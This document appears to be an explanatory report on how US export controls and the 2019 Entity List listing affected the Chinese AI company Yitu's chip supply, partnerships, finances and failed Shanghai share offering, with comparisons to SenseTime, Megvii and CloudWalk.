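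The rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As a Shanghai company, Yitu is in that group whether or not it is on the Entity List. It might still be able to rent a small amount of computing power, depending on how BIS applies "significant".

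### Yitu's entry today

BIS appears to have left Yitu's entry unchanged since October 2022. The entry still lists Yitu Technologies at the same Shanghai address, requires a license for all items subject to the EAR, and includes footnote 4. BIS still reviews the categories from 2019 and 2020 case by case and applies a presumption of denial to everything else. US screening data from June 2026, copied on FEOC Platform's *Yitu Technologies* page, also shows the footnote.

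However, that page is unreliable on Yitu's other restrictions. It wrongly places Yitu on the Treasury's main sanctions list, which would mean frozen assets, because the software matched Yitu with a different company called "New Technologies". Yitu is on the Pentagon's list, but the page shows this only because of a mistaken match with NetPosa Technologies.

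## How did the listing affect Yitu's chips, partnerships and finances?

The US listing probably made it harder for Yitu to buy chips and servers, but there is no known public record of an order, supplier or partner that it lost as a result. Yitu was still selling hardware in the first half of 2020, and it earned more abroad in those six months than in all of 2019. Its share offering in Shanghai failed in 2021, the same year that two other companies on the Entity List won approval there. Yitu's heavy spending probably contributed more to the failure than the US restrictions did.

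### Yitu's need for hardware

Yitu depended much more on hardware when the US listed it in 2019 than it had two years earlier. *China's 'AI Tiger' Yitu Technology and Its Semiconductor Ambitions* (Fu, 2020), which draws on the company's prospectus, reports that software fell from 55.9% of revenue in 2017 to about 15% in 2019. Systems that combined software with equipment made up 63.8% of sales in 2019, three times their share in 2017. A city that once bought only a face recognition program might now buy servers and cameras with the program installed.

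Yitu's cost of sales grew from 29.3 million yuan in 2017 to 258.8 million in 2019, and hardware's share of it rose from 28.0% to 67.7%. Hardware costs therefore rose from about 8 million yuan to about 175 million. This growth left Yitu more exposed to export controls because each server it sold, unlike another copy of its software, needed a processor, memory and storage, and American companies were major suppliers of all three. Nearly all of the growth came before the US restrictions, which applied only to the last 12 weeks of 2019.

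It is hard to say which American products Yitu used. Fu, Bao and Wu all wrote about Yitu's prospectus, but none of them named an American processor, server or software product in the company's supply chain or quoted anything Yitu told investors about the Entity List. More is public about other companies. According to TechNode, Megvii warned in its 2019 Hong Kong prospectus that trade restrictions could keep it from buying goods and technology. IPVM's founder, John Honovich, said Hikvision used parts from Intel, Nvidia, Seagate and Western Digital, though Hikvision executives called their reliance on US technology "relatively low". Yitu sold similar equipment, so it may well have used some of the same suppliers.

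Servers fell from 66.93% of Yitu's sales in 2019 to nearly 40% in the first half of 2020, according to The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works. A shortage of American parts after the listing could have caused this. But systems combining software and hardware still brought in 60.78% of revenue, only slightly less than in 2019, so Yitu was evidently still getting equipment.

Demand may also have changed. The public sector's share of revenue fell from 89.54% in 2019 to 58.46% in the first half of 2020. The pandemic may well have delayed Chinese public bodies' projects, while the US listing did not stop them from buying Yitu's systems.

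### Who made QuestCore?

Yitu released its own AI chip, QuestCore, in May 2019, five months before the listing, so the chip was not a response to the Entity List. *Dozens of AI Companies Launch AI Chips To Win In The Future* (Shang, 2019) reports that Yitu started work on chips in July 2017. ThinkForce, a startup whose engineers came from companies such as IBM, AMD, Intel and ZTE, did much of the design work. Yitu invested in ThinkForce, as did Sequoia Capital China and Hillhouse.

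QuestCore combined a general-purpose processor with circuits for analyzing images, so it could run a server by itself. It could perform 15 trillion operations per second on at most 20 watts, according to Huanqiu's *“求索”芯片亮相上海* (2019). At the launch, Yitu used one laptop-sized server to match faces in video from 200 cameras. Yitu said that for video analysis, the task it had designed the chip for, this server did the work of eight servers with Nvidia's P4 chips on a fifth of the energy, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI start-up launches groundbreaking chip* (2019).

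A server built around QuestCore could run without an Nvidia graphics processor or an Intel central processor. Yitu did not earn money from the chip directly but used it widely in its own products. Weeks after the US listing, Biometric Update's *Yitu to develop national open AI platform for computer vision* suggested that QuestCore might partly make up for the loss of American suppliers.

Yitu's QuestCore chip could hardly fill the whole gap left by the listing, because it was built for inference, which means running a finished model on new images. Yitu also had to train its models, and most AI companies used Nvidia's graphics processors for that. The listing did not take away any that Yitu already owned, but it made replacing or adding to them much harder.

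The manufacturer of QuestCore is also unclear. Yitu's chief innovation officer, Lu Hao, said at the launch that the chip was "100 percent designed and manufactured in China", but he did not name a factory. His statement suggests a factory on the mainland, but it doesn't rule out one in Taiwan, which official Chinese usage counts as part of China. Clarke reported in *Chinese AI startup preps accelerator IC samples* that ThinkForce had not disclosed the manufacturing process for its own AI chip either.

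The answer has mattered much more since footnote 4 took effect in October 2022, because that rule can also cover a mainland factory that uses American equipment. No public account shows whether Yitu was still ordering QuestCore chips by then.

### Partnerships before and after October 2019

Huawei and Yitu had released a joint face recognition product in 2018. Huawei was added to the Entity List in May 2019, so Yitu's listing in October put both partners under restrictions. They could still sell each other products that fell outside US export rules, and both now had a reason to prefer Chinese chips. There is no record that they stopped working together.

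Also in 2018, Yitu agreed to supply the Malaysian police with wearable face-recognition cameras. The listing did not prohibit Malaysia from buying them. There is no public record of whether the police renewed the contract, let it lapse or canceled it.

Yitu's Singapore office opened the same year. The Treasury mentioned an overseas office in December 2021 but did not say whether it was still open. Yitu's business outside China appears to have grown after the listing. By The Low Down's figures, foreign customers provided 14.53% of revenue in 2019, or about 104 million yuan, and 39.84% in the first half of 2020, or about 151 million yuan. Indonesia's Salim Group alone accounted for 10.91% of revenue in that half year.

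These figures may overstate foreign demand. Yitu's largest customer in that half year was VSTECS, which The Low Down describes as a Singapore-based distributor with a Chinese subsidiary, and a distributor's address does not show where the products ended up. If Yitu's five largest clients in 2020 were all linked to the state, as Lau wrote, Salim must have dropped out of the top five by December. Still, the figures suggest that foreign customers did not abandon Yitu as soon as the US listed it.

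Hospitals are the one area where Yitu clearly pulled back. According to Shang, more than 50 leading Chinese hospitals had adopted its medical imaging software by January 2019, and during the pandemic it supplied software to help radiologists diagnose COVID-19. In 2021, Yitu sold some of its health care businesses to a competitor. An unnamed source quoted in the South China Morning Post's *AI firm Yitu considers shifting initial public offering to Hong Kong* attributed the sale to worries about profitability before a share offering. At least some traces of the hospital work remained after the sale. In November 2021, *Pre-Consultation System Based on the Artificial Intelligence Has a Better Diagnostic Performance* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2021) still listed an author from Yitu's health care company alongside doctors at Shanghai Children's Medical Center.

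Sequoia Capital, which invested through its Chinese arm, was the clearest American tie among Yitu's investors. Neither the Entity List nor the Treasury's 2021 ban required Sequoia to give up a private stake. Reports from 2020 and 2021 still named it as a backer, and there is no known public record of a sale.

No university or American technology company has been publicly reported to have dropped Yitu as a partner. Zhu's earlier research post at MIT was a personal connection. TechNode reported that MIT began reviewing its partnership with SenseTime after the October listing, and that Rutgers University had ended its relationship with iFlytek some months earlier. Those cases make it plausible that American universities would have avoided Yitu too, but they are not evidence that any did. Yitu still took part in international research that autumn, when its new chief technology officer, Yan Shuicheng,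 appeared with QuestCore at a major computer vision conference in Seoul.

### Revenue and losses

Yitu's revenue and research spending both more than doubled in 2019. The annual revenue, research and net loss figures below come from *Yitu IPO on Track* (Fu, 2020), and the half-year revenue and net loss figures come from The Low Down. Amounts are in millions of yuan, and the last row is the net loss minus the revaluation of preferred shares.

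| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | First half of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 68.7 | 304.3 | 716.8 | about 380 |
| Research and development | 101 | 291 | 657 | more than revenue |
| Net loss | 1,168.5 | 1,168.4 | 3,647.1 | about 1,300 |
| Loss from revaluing preferred shares | 982.7 | 545.2 | 2,619.0 | 936.2 |
| Remaining loss | 185.8 | 623.2 | 1,028.1 | about 360 |

Revaluation losses can make a company's finances look worse than they are. Yitu raised money by selling preferred shares, which give investors special rights, and recorded these shares as a liability. When Yitu's estimated value rose, so did the liability, and the company recorded the increase as a loss even though it had paid out no cash.

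Without the revaluation, Yitu lost 1,028.1 million yuan in 2019, 65% more than in 2018. Revenue grew faster, by 136%, so this loss fell from about 205% of revenue to 143%. The US restrictions were in force for less than a quarter of 2019, so they can explain little of that year's loss.

The revaluations also weakly suggest that the listing did not quickly destroy Yitu's value. Yitu recorded another 936.2 million yuan in revaluation losses in the first half of 2020, when it had been on the Entity List for months, because the estimated value of its preferred shares was still rising. These estimates depend on assumptions and on the price of the latest private funding round, so they can fail to reflect problems that stock market investors would notice.

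Two published figures don't match the table. Wu gave the 2019 net loss as $54 million, but at the exchange rate she used for revenue, 3,647.1 million yuan is about $544 million. She or an editor may have dropped a digit. Bao reported a loss of 450 million yuan for the first half of 2020, which probably excludes the revaluation and one-off income such as government subsidies. Yitu received 65 million yuan of subsidies in that half, far more than before.

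### The failed share offering

On November 4, 2020, the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Yitu's application to sell shares. Yitu wanted to raise 7.51 billion yuan, more than ten times its 2019 revenue, for AI chips and other computing projects. Its parent is registered in the Cayman Islands, according to SpyLedger's *Yitu Technology*, so Yitu planned to sell Chinese depositary receipts, which trade in China and represent shares in a foreign company. Yitu would have been the first of the four dragons to list on a stock market.

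The exchange asked for more details about Yitu's business and finances, and Yitu halted the plan in June 2021, according to Caixin Global's *China’s AI Quartet Walk Through the Valley of Death* (2021). Yitu had told regulators that it expected to turn a profit by 2025 if revenue grew 35% a year and it cut expenses by 43%. Five years of such growth would have multiplied revenue by about four and a half, and Yitu would have had to achieve this while spending much less on the research and sales staff it needed for that growth.

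Yitu and its bankers formally withdrew the application on June 30. The Low Down had heard from others in the industry that Yitu planned to lay off 70% of its staff and try again, which would have left about 450 of the 1,507 people it employed in mid-2020. The 70% figure is unconfirmed. The South China Morning Post's sources confirmed that Yitu had cut jobs but gave no number, and Caixin Global put its workforce at 1,700 that November.

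By August 2021, Yitu was considering an IPO in Hong Kong and might have sought a valuation of about $4 billion. To justify that valuation, it was expanding its chip business and a newer automotive business. It could have filed before the end of the year, but there is no record of it going public there or anywhere else. In December, the Treasury's investment ban barred Americans from buying shares in any future offering. The ban may have helped end the plan, though SenseTime still went public in Hong Kong after coming under the same kind of ban that month.

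Little is public about Yitu's finances since then. *谁还记得AI四小龙？* ("Who still remembers the four AI dragons?"), published by 金融界 in October 2026, described all four companies as faded and searching for a new role. It gave recent results for SenseTime, which must publish them, and attributed the companies' trouble to their failure to find a business model that paid for itself. State funds had already invested in Yitu by 2020, so the Pentagon's description of it as indirectly state-owned may reflect those stakes rather than a later rescue with public money.

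### Comparing Yitu with the other three

Being on the Entity List did not by itself keep a company off the Shanghai market. Megvii and CloudWalk were both on the list when they applied to the same exchange where Yitu's offering failed. CloudWalk applied in December 2020, seven months after the US added it to the list, and passed the exchange's review in July 2021 after three rounds of questions. Megvii, which was added on the same day as Yitu, won approval that September.

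Yitu was weaker than its rivals in ways that would have worried the exchange anyway. Caixin Global calculated that the four companies together had operating losses equal to 85% of their revenue from 2018 to 2020. Excluding revaluations, Yitu's loss was about 160% of its revenue in 2018 and 2019 combined. Its sales expenses were 41.7% of revenue, compared with 15.1% at Megvii in the first half of 2019. Security work brought in 98% of Yitu's 2020 revenue, compared with a little over 60% at Megvii and CloudWalk.

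This dependence left Yitu vulnerable to competition and to cuts in government budgets. Hikvision, which already sold cameras to many of the same customers, was investing heavily in its own software, and Alibaba and Tencent were also entering the market. Hikvision faced the same US license requirement as Yitu, so the listing can't explain why Hikvision was gaining ground.

The pandemic's effect is harder to judge. It brought attention to Yitu's medical software and lowered its marketing costs, but it may also have delayed city projects. All four companies went through the pandemic and two still passed the exchange's review, so the pandemic alone explains Yitu's failure no better than the Entity List does.

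Getting approval did not guarantee success either. Megvii is still private. CloudWalk floated in Shanghai, but its 2024 revenue fell 36.69% to 398 million yuan, a little more than half of Yitu's 2019 revenue, according to a filing under its Chinese name, 云从科技 (2025). SenseTime's revenue grew 23.4% to 2.91 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. It also reported a net profit for that period, but only because of investment gains and the sale of subsidiaries. Companies under similar US restrictions have had very different results.

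All four dragons were on the Entity List by May 2020, so comparing them can show that a restricted company could still sell shares or grow, but not how much better any of them would have done without the restrictions. Wu blamed the US blacklist for the fundraising problems of Chinese AI companies in general, and investors may have paid less for shares in all four because of it. If so, Yitu could least afford the lower price, because its losses were the largest relative to its sales.

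There is a stronger case that the listing directly affected Yitu after October 2022, when footnote 4 put its foreign-made chips at risk. But by then Yitu had already cut staff, sold part of its health care business and lost its chance to raise 7.51 billion yuan in Shanghai.
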